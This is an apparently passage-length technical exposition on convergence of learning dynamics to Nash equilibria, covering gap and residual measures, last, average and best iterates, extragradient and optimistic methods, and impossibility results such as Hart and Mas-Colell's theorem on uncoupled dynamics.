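Strong monotonicity also gives an explicit constant. A game is strongly monotone if there is a μ > 0 such that, for all profiles x and y,

(v(y) − v(x)) · (y − x) ≤ −μ‖y − x‖².

Let d now be the straight-line distance from x to the equilibrium x*. Setting y = x* and using v(x*) · (x − x*) ≤ 0, which holds at any equilibrium, gives v(x) · (x* − x) ≥ μd². The left side is at most the linearised gap, and it is also at most the tangent residual T times d. So

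d ≤ √(linearised gap ÷ μ) and d ≤ T ÷ μ.

*Computation of Strong Solutions to Stochastic Variational Inequalities* (2026) states both bounds and recommends the residual as the measure of accuracy. For the player with payoff 1 − x² who plays 0.1, μ is 2 and T is 0.2, so the second bound is 0.1, which is the exact distance to equilibrium. The linearised gap is 0.22, which gives a looser bound of 0.33.

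The bound on distance to equilibrium has an extra factor of 1 + L when it uses the natural residual, where L limits how fast the payoff gradients change. *Variational Inequalities Governed By Strongly Pseudomonotone Operators* (2018) credits Facchinei and Pang with a bound of this type and cites a counterexample showing that it fails without such a limit.

No finite game with mixed strategies is strongly monotone. A player's payoff vector does not depend on that player's own strategy, so if y differs from x only in that strategy, the left side of the condition is zero. Adding an entropy bonus with temperature τ to a monotone game, such as a two-player zero-sum game, makes it strongly monotone with μ at least τ. The bound then limits the distance to the quantal response equilibrium, which may be some distance from the Nash equilibrium of the original game.

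### Payoffs can differ too

Murphy points out that players' payoffs at an ε-Nash equilibrium can also be very different from those at an exact one. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Suppose two players repeat this game for 100 rounds and care about their average payoff.

In every Nash equilibrium, the players defect in all 100 rounds. Otherwise there would be a last round in which some player might cooperate. That player would earn 1 more by defecting in that round, and could still secure 1 in every later round, the same as they would have earned anyway. So each player's average payoff per round in equilibrium is 1.

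Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for the rest of the game. The best deviation is to defect in round 100, which gains 1 in total, or 0.01 per round. The profile is therefore a 0.01-Nash equilibrium, and both players earn 2 per round, twice their exact equilibrium payoff.

In two-player zero-sum games, a small gap means that payoffs are close to equilibrium payoffs. If neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, player 1's payoff is within ε of the value of the game. Player 1's best response earns at least the value, so player 1's payoff is at most ε below it. By the same argument for player 2, player 1's payoff is at most ε above it.

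In other two-player games it can be hard even to find out how far apart the ε-Nash equilibria are. In *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016) prove that, for every ε below ⅛, deciding whether a game has two ε-Nash equilibria at least a given distance apart takes more than polynomial time. The proof assumes the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles. They prove a similar result for finding an ε-Nash equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best available.

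### Which equilibrium?

A gap of exactly zero does not show which equilibrium the players have reached. If two players each earn 1 for choosing the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise, both playing heads, both playing tails and both mixing evenly are equilibria. Each player earns 1 in the first two and ½ on average in the third. *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (2026) distinguishes them by their index, a number calculated from the payoffs that is +1 or −1 in almost all symmetric two-player games. The pure equilibria have index +1, and the even mixture has index −1. Only equilibria with index +1 can be learned, in the sense that some rule that adjusts play towards better payoffs converges to them. A learner exactly at the even mixture would have zero gap and zero residue, but would not be expected to stay there.

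In two-player zero-sum games, all equilibria give a player the same payoff, so researchers often treat the methods for finding them as interchangeable. In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) tested this assumption on small games whose equilibria are known exactly. The methods included regularised Nash dynamics, which repeatedly updates a reference strategy, and CFR+, which favours actions with high accumulated regret and reports an average of its strategies.

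In one of the games, player 1 has two risky actions and a safe one, and any strategy that plays them with probabilities p, 2p and 1 − 3p is an equilibrium strategy. Starting from equal probabilities, regularised Nash dynamics reached p = 0.218, the most evenly spread equilibrium, which plays safe about 35% of the time. CFR+ reached p = 0.275, which plays safe about 17% of the time. Running CFR+ for 200,000 rounds instead of 2,000 reduced the total gap but moved p from 0.272 to 0.283, further from the value that regularised Nash dynamics reached.

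Leal then generated 180 random games of this type. In the 162 where both methods converged, regularised Nash dynamics always found the most evenly spread equilibrium, while CFR+ found a less even one in 94% of them. The equilibrium that regularised Nash dynamics finds also depends on its starting reference. In Kuhn poker, different starting references led it to bluffing frequencies between 0.08 and 0.18, all of which belong to exact equilibria.

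The choice of equilibrium matters only against opponents who make mistakes, and in these tests it changed the payoff by less than 0.02. The games were tiny, and Leal only conjectures the general rule that the method picks the equilibrium closest to its reference. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* proves a similar rule for optimistic learning in a symmetrised version of the games it studies, where play converges to the equilibrium with the smallest divergence from the starting profile.

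Some methods approach the set of equilibria without converging to any one of them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) considers games where a player's equilibrium strategies fill a region and all give every action positive probability. If that player's average strategy starts outside the region, its distance to the region tends to zero, but it never converges to a single point. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves that scale-invariant regret matching, which chooses actions in proportion to their accumulated regret, does converge to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

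### When a small gap is enough

One reply to these examples is that the distance to an exact equilibrium may not matter. Suppose a player must pay c to change strategy, perhaps to retrain software or renegotiate a contract. If the gap is less than c, nobody has a reason to change, and the profile is an exact equilibrium of the game that includes the cost. Etessami and Yannakakis accept this argument for games and markets, where a weak approximation describes players with little to gain from changing strategy.

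*A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that Nash equilibrium is the only rule for selecting profiles in games that satisfies three axioms together. It also proves that, when payoffs have a fixed range, any rule that approximately satisfies the axioms selects only ε-Nash equilibria. These profiles need not be close to an exact equilibrium, so nearly rational choice implies a small gap but not a small distance.

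The reply requires the gap and the cost to be in the same units. A gap of 0.01 per round adds up to 10 over 1,000 rounds, so a one-off switching cost of 1 would not stop a player from switching. Learning rules also don't usually include such costs.

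## Should the last, the best or the average strategies be measured?

The gap and the residues each apply to a single profile, but learners produce a new profile every round, so after T rounds researchers usually measure one of three profiles. The last iterate is the profile the players used in round T. The average iterate gives each player the average of its own strategies over all T rounds. The best iterate is the profile with the smallest gap among the T profiles played.

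The choice can determine whether play appears to reach equilibrium. Suppose play in two-player matching pennies cycles through heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads. In every round one player earns 0 and could earn 1 by switching, so the last and best iterates both have a gap of 1. But after every four rounds each player has shown heads half the time, so the average iterate is the exact equilibrium and its gap is 0.

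Someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium can use the average strategies, but studying what bidding programs do in a market requires the last iterate, because nobody there plays the average. The best iterate is also useful for computation, but finding it means computing the gap in every round, which independent learners can't do because each knows only its own gain.

### Average strategies and regret

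In some games, the players' regrets determine the gap of the average iterate exactly. A zero-sum polymatrix game is a network of two-player games in which all the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Let x̄ be the average iterate and Rᵢ player i's average regret. Then

total(x̄) = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ.

Freund and Schapire proved this kind of result for two players, and Cai and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on averaging, prove the version for networks. The proof has three steps:

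1. The total gap of x̄ is the sum of the largest entries of the players' payoff vectors at x̄, minus the sum of their payoffs at x̄. The payoffs add up to zero, so only the largest entries remain.
2. In a polymatrix game, each entry of a payoff vector is a sum of terms that are linear in one opponent's strategy. So a player's payoff vector at x̄ is the average of its payoff vectors over the T rounds, and the largest entry is what the best single action would have earned on average.
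3. The payoffs that the players actually earned also add up to zero in every round, so subtracting their averages changes nothing. Each player's term is now the best single action's average payoff minus the player's own average payoff, which is the average regret.

In the matching-pennies cycle, both players earn ½ on average and no fixed action would have earned more, so both regrets are zero. The total gap of the average strategies is therefore zero too. The identity also implies that the regrets in these games can't sum to a negative number, because a total gap can't be negative.

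### Where the identity fails

In other games, the payoffs in steps 1 and 3 may not cancel. Two-player games are always polymatrix, so step 2 still holds, and keeping the payoffs in the calculation gives

total(x̄) = R₁ + R₂ + (average total payoff over the rounds) − (total payoff at x̄).

The battle of the sexes shows how large the difference can be. Two people each choose opera or football. If both choose opera, player 1 earns 2 and player 2 earns 1. If both choose football, the payoffs are swapped, and if they choose differently, both earn 0. Suppose both go to the opera in odd rounds and to football in even rounds.

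Each round's profile is an exact equilibrium, so its gap is 0. Both players earn 1.5 on average, while the best fixed action would have earned 1, so each has an average regret of −0.5. In the average iterate, each player independently chooses opera with probability ½, so they make different choices half the time and each earns 0.75. Player 1 could earn 1 by always choosing opera. The gap is therefore 0.25 and the total gap is 0.5, which matches the formula's −1 + 3 − 1.5.

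The strategies also never converge. Each round moves the profile by a distance of 2, the largest possible in this game, although the natural residual is zero in every round. The natural residual measures how far a gradient step would move the profile, and these players don't take gradient steps.

A learning rule can behave this way. A player can follow the schedule while tracking its regret, and switch to a standard low-regret rule if its regret exceeds a set level. That player has vanishing average regret against any opponents, and two such players alternate forever.

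Step 2 fails when a payoff depends on two opponents at once. Suppose player 1's action pays 1 only if players 2 and 3 both show heads, and those two alternate between both showing heads and both showing tails. The action earns ½ on average, but only ¼ against their average strategies. So with three or more players, zero-sum payoffs don't guarantee that the average strategies approach equilibrium. For example, the battle of the sexes becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who pays the other two their winnings. This player has only one action and so no regret, but the average strategies still have a gap of 0.25.

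### What vanishing regret guarantees

In every finite game, vanishing regret still brings the distribution of joint play close to the coarse correlated equilibria. One samples from this distribution by picking one of the T rounds at random and then drawing all players' actions from that round's profile.

Player i's expected payoff under this distribution is its average payoff over the rounds. If it switched to a fixed action chosen in advance, it would expect to earn what that action would have averaged over the same rounds. Its average regret is the gain from the best such switch. So if every player's average regret is at most ε, no one can gain more than ε this way, and the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to ε.

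This argument doesn't use linearity, because the distribution preserves the link between the players' choices. In the battle of the sexes, it puts probability ½ on both choosing opera and ½ on both choosing football, which no profile of independent strategies can do. Golowich and colleagues note that much of the research is about when this guarantee strengthens to Nash equilibrium. Outside games such as zero-sum polymatrix games, falling regret alone therefore doesn't show whether the epsilon-Nash gap is shrinking.

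### Playing the average

Standard low-regret rules keep total regret below a constant times √T against any opponents. By the identity, the gap of the average iterate then shrinks at a rate of 1/√T in zero-sum polymatrix games. Optimistic multiplicative weights does better when everyone uses it. A player with d actions and step size η has total regret of at most

(ln d) ÷ η + η · (sum of squared changes in its payoff vector) − (sum of squared changes in its strategy) ÷ (4η).

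A player's payoff vector changes only when its opponents move, so movement that adds to one player's regret bound subtracts from another's. With n players and η at most 1/(2(n − 1)), the subtracted terms are at least as large as the added ones, and total regret stays below a constant however many rounds are played. For two players with 100 actions each and η = ½, the total gap of the average strategies is at most 18.4/T, which is below 0.01 after 2,000 rounds.

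The 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues turns this guarantee about the average into one about the last iterate. Each player runs a learning rule privately and plays the running average of the strategies it produces. The rule needs the payoffs that would have resulted if every player had played the strategies from their own rule, which the player can recover because payoffs are linear in the opponents' strategies. In round t, the player multiplies the observed payoff vector by t and subtracts the sum of the previously recovered vectors. If heads pays 0.6 in round 1 and 0.5 in round 2, the recovered payoff for heads in round 2 is 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4.

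With optimistic multiplicative weights as the private rule, the profile actually played in round T has a gap of order (log d)/T. The guarantee holds in every round, which matters because players could meet a guarantee for only a final round, fixed in advance, by using any low-regret rule until then and playing the average once at the end. Methods that add a fixed entropy bonus reach a rate of (log T)/T, but T must be known beforehand. When the bonus shrinks over time instead, the proven rate for every round is only about T^(−1/4).

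The reduction depends on everyone using it. If an opponent departs from it in round 1,000 and changes a player's payoff by 0.01, the payoff that player recovers changes by 10. Cai and colleagues suggest that each player track their own regret and switch to a standard rule if it exceeds order log T, which can't happen when everyone follows the reduction. The reduction also doesn't extend to payoffs that are concave rather than linear in a player's own strategy.

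### Gradient methods and the last iterate

Extragradient and optimistic gradient methods converge in the last iterate without averaging. The optimistic method uses the previous round's payoffs in place of the extragradient trial step, so it needs only one payoff evaluation per round.

Two-player matching pennies shows why the trial step helps. Near the equilibrium, plain gradient ascent with step size η multiplies the distance to equilibrium by √(1 + η²) each round, so play spirals outwards. The extragradient method multiplies it by √(1 − η² + η⁴). At η = 0.5 these factors are 1.12 and 0.90, so after 45 extragradient rounds less than 1% of the starting distance remains.

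For monotone games in general, the guarantee is much slower. Golowich and colleagues proved a rate of 1/√T for the total gap under the optimistic method when strategies have no boundaries. Cai and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on the extragradient method, extended it to any convex strategy sets, including probabilities, for both methods and for the gap, the natural residual and the tangent residual. For extragradient, the tangent residual after T rounds is at most

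3D ÷ (η · √(1 − (ηL)²) · √T),

where D is the starting distance to an equilibrium and L limits how fast the payoff vectors change. In matching pennies with η = 0.5, this gives 0.69D after 100 rounds. The true value is about 0.00003D.

The bound is loose for any one game, but no faster rate holds for all games at once. Multiplying the payoffs in matching pennies by a small number σ changes the extragradient factor to √(1 − (ησ)² + (ησ)⁴). With η = 0.5 and σ = 0.02, 61% of the starting distance remains after 10,000 rounds. For any other number of rounds T, choosing σ = 1/(η√T) also leaves about 61% of the distance, and a tangent residual of about 0.61D/(η√T). The method eventually converges exponentially fast in each of these games, but no single exponential rate holds for all of them. Golowich and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for a wide class of methods that, like these two, use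 a fixed formula to compute the next profile from a fixed number of recent ones.

For the same methods, the average iterate converges at a rate of 1/T, faster than the last iterate. Accelerated versions of the gradient methods also reach 1/T in the last iterate, but with a constant that grows polynomially with the number of actions.

### When the last iterate is arbitrarily slow

In two-player zero-sum games, the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights eventually converges to a Nash equilibrium. However, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024) showed that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow, even with two actions per player. For any number of rounds, there is a game in which the last iterate still has a large Nash gap.

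This happens because the rule's probabilities depend on the sum of all past payoffs. Suppose an action has fallen behind by a total of 50 and η is 0.1, so the odds of playing it are about 0.007 to 1. If it starts to earn 0.1 more per round than the alternative, it needs 500 rounds to catch up. For much of that time, the player could gain nearly 0.1 per round by switching to it.

*On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (2025) shows that, for this rule in games with two actions per player, the best iterate's gap shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/6), but the expected gap of a round chosen at random, which equals the mean gap over all rounds, has no polynomial rate. So a run can contain a round very close to equilibrium while most of its rounds are not. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) links the rule's speed of convergence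 to the geometry of an energy-like quantity that the optimistic step reduces.

Other rules that multiply probabilities can do better. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant that takes a very large trial step, close to a best response, and then a small real one. It proves that the duality gap shrinks by a constant factor per round until play reaches an approximate equilibrium. If the equilibrium is unique, the gap keeps shrinking this way as play converges to the exact equilibrium. The factor depends on the game. The paper also proves that the variant, like the extragradient method, isn't a low-regret rule. Both rules converge when everyone uses them but don't protect a player against opponents who behave differently.

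Regret matching has a similar split. The last iterate of the older versions can fail to converge in a game with three actions per player, while that of the scale-invariant version always converges to one equilibrium. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* gives an exact exponential rate for the scale-invariant version near a unique equilibrium, provided that the rule's limiting step size is small enough relative to the payoffs. The limit could be calculated reliably in 184 of 216 random games, and all 184 met this condition. The median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.000.

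### Learning from one's own payoffs

Under bandit feedback, players can't see the payoff vectors, so the averaging scheme has to estimate them. In stage t, Cai and colleagues' version holds the strategies fixed for about t⁴ rounds and samples actions to make the estimate. The gap in stage t is about 1/t, and the first t stages take about t⁵ rounds, so the gap shrinks at a rate of about T^(−1/5) over T rounds.

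Newer work has nearly settled how much faster a rule can be in two-player zero-sum games. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that, if players learn independently, the root-mean-square error of the last iterate can't shrink faster than T^(−1/4), and gives a method that reaches this rate. The corresponding rate is T^(−1/3) for the last iterate's mean error and T^(−1/2) for average strategies. Halving the error takes 4 times as many rounds at T^(−1/2) but 16 times as many at T^(−1/4). *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) reaches about T^(−1/4) for any convex strategy sets.

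Getting the last iterate close to equilibrium is harder because the payoffs of a player's actions become nearly equal as an opponent approaches equilibrium. The player then needs more and more samples to tell which action is better.

### Beyond zero-sum games

The regret identity implies that the sum of regrets in a zero-sum polymatrix game is never negative. Zhou, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest*, use a weighted version of this property to define a class of games. In these games the regrets, each multiplied by a fixed positive weight, add up to at least zero however the players behave. The battle of the sexes isn't in this class, because both regrets are negative when the players alternate between its two pure equilibria.

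The proof uses a small residue to obtain a small gap. For optimistic methods, the weighted sum of regrets is at most a constant minus a multiple of the sum of squared movements. The weighted sum can't be negative, so the squared movements add up to at most a constant, and at least one of T rounds must have a movement of order 1/√T or less. With a fixed step size and a rule such as projected gradient ascent, a small movement means that no player can gain much by deviating, so the best iterate's gap is of order 1/√T. If the game's equilibria are isolated points, the strategies also converge to one of them. The theorem doesn't cover multiplicative weights, because under that rule the strategies can move very little while a player could still gain a lot by deviating.

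Harmonic games belong to this class. In a harmonic game, each player has a fixed positive weight, and at every combination of actions the weighted gains and losses from all single-player switches add up to zero. Matching pennies is an example, because in every outcome the loser would gain 1 by switching and the winner would lose 1. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* proves that, under a mild condition on the game, optimistic and extragradient methods approach an equilibrium exponentially fast, with an exponent that depends on the game. The rate is for a divergence from the equilibrium, and it implies a rate for the gap. Without the optimistic step, the same rules move away from equilibrium in polymatrix harmonic games.

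Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games*, show that plain gradient ascent is enough in a narrower class, even when the players see only noisy gradients. A game is co-coercive if there is a λ > 0 such that

(v(y) − v(x)) · (y − x) ≤ −λ‖v(y) − v(x)‖²

for all profiles x and y, where v joins the players' gradients. For example, two players choose any real numbers and earn −½x₁² − x₁x₂ and −½x₂² − x₁x₂. Every profile with x₁ + x₂ = 0 is an equilibrium. With step sizes proportional to t^(−2/3), the expected squared length of the gradient in round t is at most of order (log t)/t^(1/3). In the example, the squared gradient of each player is exactly twice what that player could gain, so the expected gains shrink at the same rate. Matching pennies isn't co-coercive, and plain gradient ascent spirals away from its equilibrium even without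 noise.

| Method | Games | Measure | Iterate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Zero-sum polymatrix | Total gap | Average | (log d)/T |
| Same | Two-player zero-sum, two actions each | Total gap | Best | T^(−1/6) |
| Same | Two-player zero-sum | Total gap | Last | None that holds in every game |
| Playing the running average | Zero-sum polymatrix | Gap | Last | (log d)/T; about T^(−1/5) with bandit feedback |
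| Extragradient, optimistic gradient | Monotone | Gap, natural and tangent residual | Last | 1/√T |
| Optimistic methods with smooth penalties | Non-negative weighted regret | Gap | Best | 1/√T |
| Optimistic and extragradient versions of regularised learning | Harmonic, with a regularity condition | Divergence from equilibrium | Last | Exponential, depending on the game |
| Gradient ascent with noise | Co-coercive, no boundaries | Expected squared gradient | Last | (log T)/T^(1/3) |

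### Measures that rise on the way down

A last-iterate guarantee limits the measure in each round but doesn't make it fall in every round. Here is the extragradient method with η = 0.5 in two-player matching pennies, starting with heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7:

| Round | Player 1 heads | Player 2 heads | Gap | Total gap | Tangent residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.283 |
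| 1 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 0.130 | 0.250 | 0.255 |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.563 | 0.169 | 0.213 | 0.230 |
| 3 | 0.644 | 0.472 | 0.136 | 0.172 | 0.207 |
| 4 | 0.594 | 0.407 | 0.110 | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| 5 | 0.524 | 0.383 | 0.122 | 0.140 | 0.168 |

Play spirals inwards, and the tangent residual falls by 10% every round. The total gap rises in rounds 1 and 4, and the gap rises in rounds 2 and 5. In this game the total gap is the sum of the two players' distances from ½, while the tangent residual is proportional to the straight-line distance from the equilibrium. At the same straight-line distance, the total gap is 41% larger when both players are equally far from ½ than when only one player is away from it. So as play rotates around the equilibrium, the total gap can rise even while play gets closer.

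The tangent residual never increases under extragradient in any monotone game if η is below 1/L. The proof is short away from the boundary. Let v₀, v′ and v₁ be the joint payoff gradients at the current, trial and new profiles.

1. The real step is ηv′. Monotonicity says that the change in the gradient and the change in the profile have a dot product of at most zero, so (v₁ − v₀) · v′ ≤ 0.
2. The trial and new profiles differ by η(v′ − v₀). The gradient changes at a rate of at most L and ηL is below 1, so ‖v₁ − v′‖ ≤ ‖v₀ − v′‖.
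3. Squaring both sides of step 2 and expanding gives ‖v₁‖² ≤ ‖v₀‖² + 2v′ · (v₁ − v₀). By step 1 the last term is at most zero, so ‖v₁‖ ≤ ‖v₀‖.

Boundaries make the proof much harder. Cai and colleagues first found a proof that handles them through a computer search, which produced an identity between polynomials in 27 variables, and they later simplified the proof. The last iterate's 1/√T rate arises because the squared distance to equilibrium falls each round by at least a fixed fraction of the squared trial step. The trial steps therefore can't all stay long, and some round must have a tangent residual of order 1/√T. Since the residual never rises afterwards, it is no larger in the last round.

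The natural residual lacks this property because the boundary can cut its step short. In the run where its square went from 0.152 to 0.136 and then to 0.161, two players each choose two numbers between 0 and 10. One of the four numbers is close to 0 and moving towards it, so the natural residual counts only its distance from 0. Over the two steps, that number's contribution to the square falls from 0.097 to 0.038, while the contribution of the other three rises from 0.055 to 0.124. The tangent residual counts the whole slope for that number, and its square falls from 0.434 to 0.415 to 0.397.

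### Reading a curve and stopping early

A short rise in the gap is therefore weak evidence that learning has gone wrong. A program that stopped at the first rise in total gap would end the run in the table after one round. The window for judging progress should be longer than a quarter turn around the equilibrium, which in this game takes about 3 rounds at η = 0.5 and about 16 at η = 0.1.

A rise in the tangent residual is more informative. Under extragradient with exact payoffs, it means the step size is too large or the game isn't monotone. In three-player matching pennies, which isn't monotone, one extragradient step with η = 0.5 from (0.6, 0.7, 0.5) raises it from 0.316 to 0.402. The test doesn't carry over directly to the optimistic method. Cai and colleagues prove that this method never increases the sum of two terms, the squared tangent residual at the current profile and the squared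 distance between the payoff gradient there and the one at the trial profile used to reach it.

A profile with a gap below the target is an ε-Nash equilibrium, so a program that only needs a profile can save it and stop. If the learners keep playing, a low gap in one round doesn't limit the gap in later rounds. In monotone games under extragradient, the tangent residual does limit later gaps, because from the round where it is measured, no player can gain more than √2 times the residual by deviating. In round 5 above, the gap is 0.122, and by this bound it will never again exceed 0.238.

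Plots of the lowest gap so far need particular care because the curve can't rise, whatever the learners do. If the two players in the table use plain gradient ascent instead, the lowest gap so far reaches 0.16 in round 1 and stays there, while the gap of their current strategies rises to 0.47 by round 6.

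## Why do some learning dynamics never reach a Nash equilibrium?

In three-player matching pennies, gradient ascent almost never reaches the only equilibrium, even from a start right beside it. Let a, b and c be the amounts by which the heads probabilities of players 1, 2 and 3 exceed one half. Player 1 earns ½ + b from heads and ½ − b from tails, so a gradient step of size η raises its probability of heads by ηb. Player 2's step adds ηc. Player 3 wants to differ from player 1, so its step subtracts ηa. With small steps, and with time measured as η times the number of rounds, play follows

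a′ = b, b′ = c, c′ = −a,

where the dash means rate of change. Differentiating a three times gives a‴ = −a, so a solution of the form e^(λt) requires λ³ = −1. The three roots are λ = −1 and λ = ½ ± 0.87i, the eigenvalues of the system. Deviations shrink where the real part is negative and grow where it is positive, and an imaginary part makes them rotate.

The root −1 means that deviations shrink along a single line, on which players 1 and 3 favour one side of the coin and player 2 favours the other by the same amount. Every other deviation has a part that rotates and doubles in size about every 1.4 units of time, so the equilibrium is unstable.

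When play starts close to the shrinking line, this may not be visible for a while. The table shows gradient ascent with η = 0.1, starting from heads probabilities of 0.701, 0.3 and 0.7. This start is off the line by only 0.001 in one probability.

| Round | Player 1 heads | Player 2 heads | Player 3 heads | Gap | Tangent residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.701 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.281 | 0.491 |
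| 10 | 0.571 | 0.430 | 0.569 | 0.080 | 0.171 |
| 20 | 0.524 | 0.474 | 0.523 | 0.027 | 0.060 |
| 40 | 0.498 | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.504 | 0.514 | 0.512 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| 80 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.468 | 0.039 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.455 | 0.378 | 0.423 | 0.111 | 0.213 |
| 120 | 0.185 | 0.474 | 0.789 | 0.304 | 0.605 |

At round 40, both measures are at about 2% of their starting values, so someone who stopped there would report convergence. Soon after round 120, the probabilities start to reach 0 and 1, and play settles into a cycle in which players 3, 2 and 1 change sides in turn. With small steps, one cycle takes 9 units of time, or about 90 rounds here. The gap ranges between 0.33 and 0.75 in every cycle.

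Players who start exactly on the line do reach the equilibrium, but the line has no volume. Mazumdar and colleagues prove in general that, for gradient learning with small enough steps, the starting points that lead to a strict saddle (a rest point with some shrinking and some growing directions) have measure zero. Players who start at random in a tiny ball around such a point still leave it. In practice, even players who start on the line can drift away, because a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ off the line grows by about 5.4% per round and reaches 0.1 after about 660 rounds.

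The extragradient method does not help in this game. In two-player matching pennies the eigenvalues are ±i, so play would circle forever if the steps were infinitely small. Plain gradient ascent drifts outward there because of an error of order η², which the trial step in extragradient corrects. In this game the outward push is of order η, so the trial step does not remove it. At η = 0.5, the growing part is multiplied by 1.32 per round under plain gradient ascent and by 1.30 under extragradient.

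### Fictitious play in the same game

*Three Problems in Learning Mixed-Strategy Equilibria* (Jordan, 1993) showed that fictitious play fails to converge in this game. Under fictitious play, a player switches sides when the average past play of the player it watches crosses one half.

The long-run pattern can be worked out by hand. Let k be the total number of rounds played at one change of side divided by the total at the next. In a pattern that repeats, k must satisfy k³ − 2k + 1 = 0. One root is k = 1, which is the equilibrium itself, and the other root between 0 and 1 is k ≈ 0.618. At this second root, the total number of rounds grows by a factor of about 1.618 in each phase and about 18 in a lap of six phases, so a lap that begins at round 1,000 ends near round 18,000.

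On this cycle, the players' averages swing between 0.19 and 0.81. They change less and less from one round to the next, but their Nash gap stays between 0.19 and 0.20.

### Chaos

With two players and two actions each, a profile is a point in a square. In two dimensions, a path that follows a continuous rule cannot cross itself, so play approaches a rest point, a cycle, or a loop of rest points joined by paths. In three or more dimensions, play can also be chaotic, meaning that it never repeats and that small differences at the start lead to very different paths.

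Mazumdar and colleagues point out that the Lorenz system, the standard example of chaos, is the gradient dynamics of a three-player game. Suppose that the players choose numbers x, y and z and earn

10(xy − ½x²), xy(28 − z) − ½y² and xyz − (4/3)z².

Each player's payoff is concave in that player's own number, so every point where all three gradients are zero is an exact Nash equilibrium. The game has three equilibria, (0, 0, 0), (8.49, 8.49, 27) and (−8.49, −8.49, 27), and all are unstable. Play circles the last two forever, switching between them at irregular times. The gap drops temporarily whenever play passes near an equilibrium.

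Low regret does not guarantee that play settles down. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists results in which average play has strong guarantees but the play itself diverges, cycles or is formally chaotic.

### Learners who know only their own payoffs

These examples show only that particular rules fail. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no uncoupled rule can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if the change in a player's strategy may depend on everyone's current strategies and on the player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Gradient ascent is uncoupled. The theorem also covers rules that are not designed to raise anyone's payoff.

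Its conditions are specific. Time is continuous, and each player's rate of change is a smooth function of the current profile, without memory or chance. Every game in the family has exactly one equilibrium. The rule must converge to it from every start, and all eigenvalues there must have negative real parts. Under these conditions, no uncoupled rule works for every game in a family that contains all the games close to three-player matching pennies, however small the neighbourhood. The proof runs as follows:

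1. Let player 3 earn r instead of 1 when it wins by showing heads, with r close to 1. Player 3 is willing to mix only if r(1 − p₁) = p₁. The equilibrium therefore has p₁ = r/(1 + r), while p₂ and p₃ stay at ½.
2. A rule that converges in this game must leave play at rest at its equilibrium, so player 1 does not move at (p₁, ½, ½).
3. Player 1 has the same payoffs in this game as in the original one, and its rule cannot use player 3's payoffs. So player 1 does not move at (p₁, ½, ½) in the original game either, for any p₁ near ½.
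4. Near the equilibrium, then, player 1's rate of change does not depend on player 1's own deviation. The same holds for the other two players. The matrix of these dependences has only zeros on its diagonal, and the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal. Eigenvalues that add up to zero cannot all have negative real parts.

For gradient ascent the sum is −1 + ½ + ½ = 0, as the theorem requires.

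If players knew one another's payoffs, they could compute the equilibrium and move straight towards it. Hart and Mas-Colell give this as an example of a rule that converges but is not uncoupled. They also note that if each player knows its own payoffs and the strategies being played, and responds rationally, that is enough for the players to be in equilibrium but does not guarantee that they will reach one. Uncoupled rules can, however, converge to correlated equilibria, in which the players' choices may be linked.

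The theorem does not rule out convergence for dynamics that use memory or randomness. According to Milionis and colleagues, one of the random procedures in Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, is uncoupled and converges to approximate equilibria. The reference-updating method of Lu and colleagues uses memory, since each player stores a reference strategy as well as its current one, and it settles near the equilibrium of three-player matching pennies at temperatures between ¼ and ½.

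### Any continuous rule

Milionis and colleagues drop the restriction on information and allow any continuous, deterministic, memoryless rule, even one that uses every player's payoffs. They prove that in some games no such rule converges to Nash equilibrium, under a strict definition of convergence. Their example is a two-player game from Kohlberg and Mertens in which each player chooses A, B or C. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

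| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria: AA, AC, BC, BB, CB and CA. Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one player's action. Every mixture between neighbours is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategy profiles.

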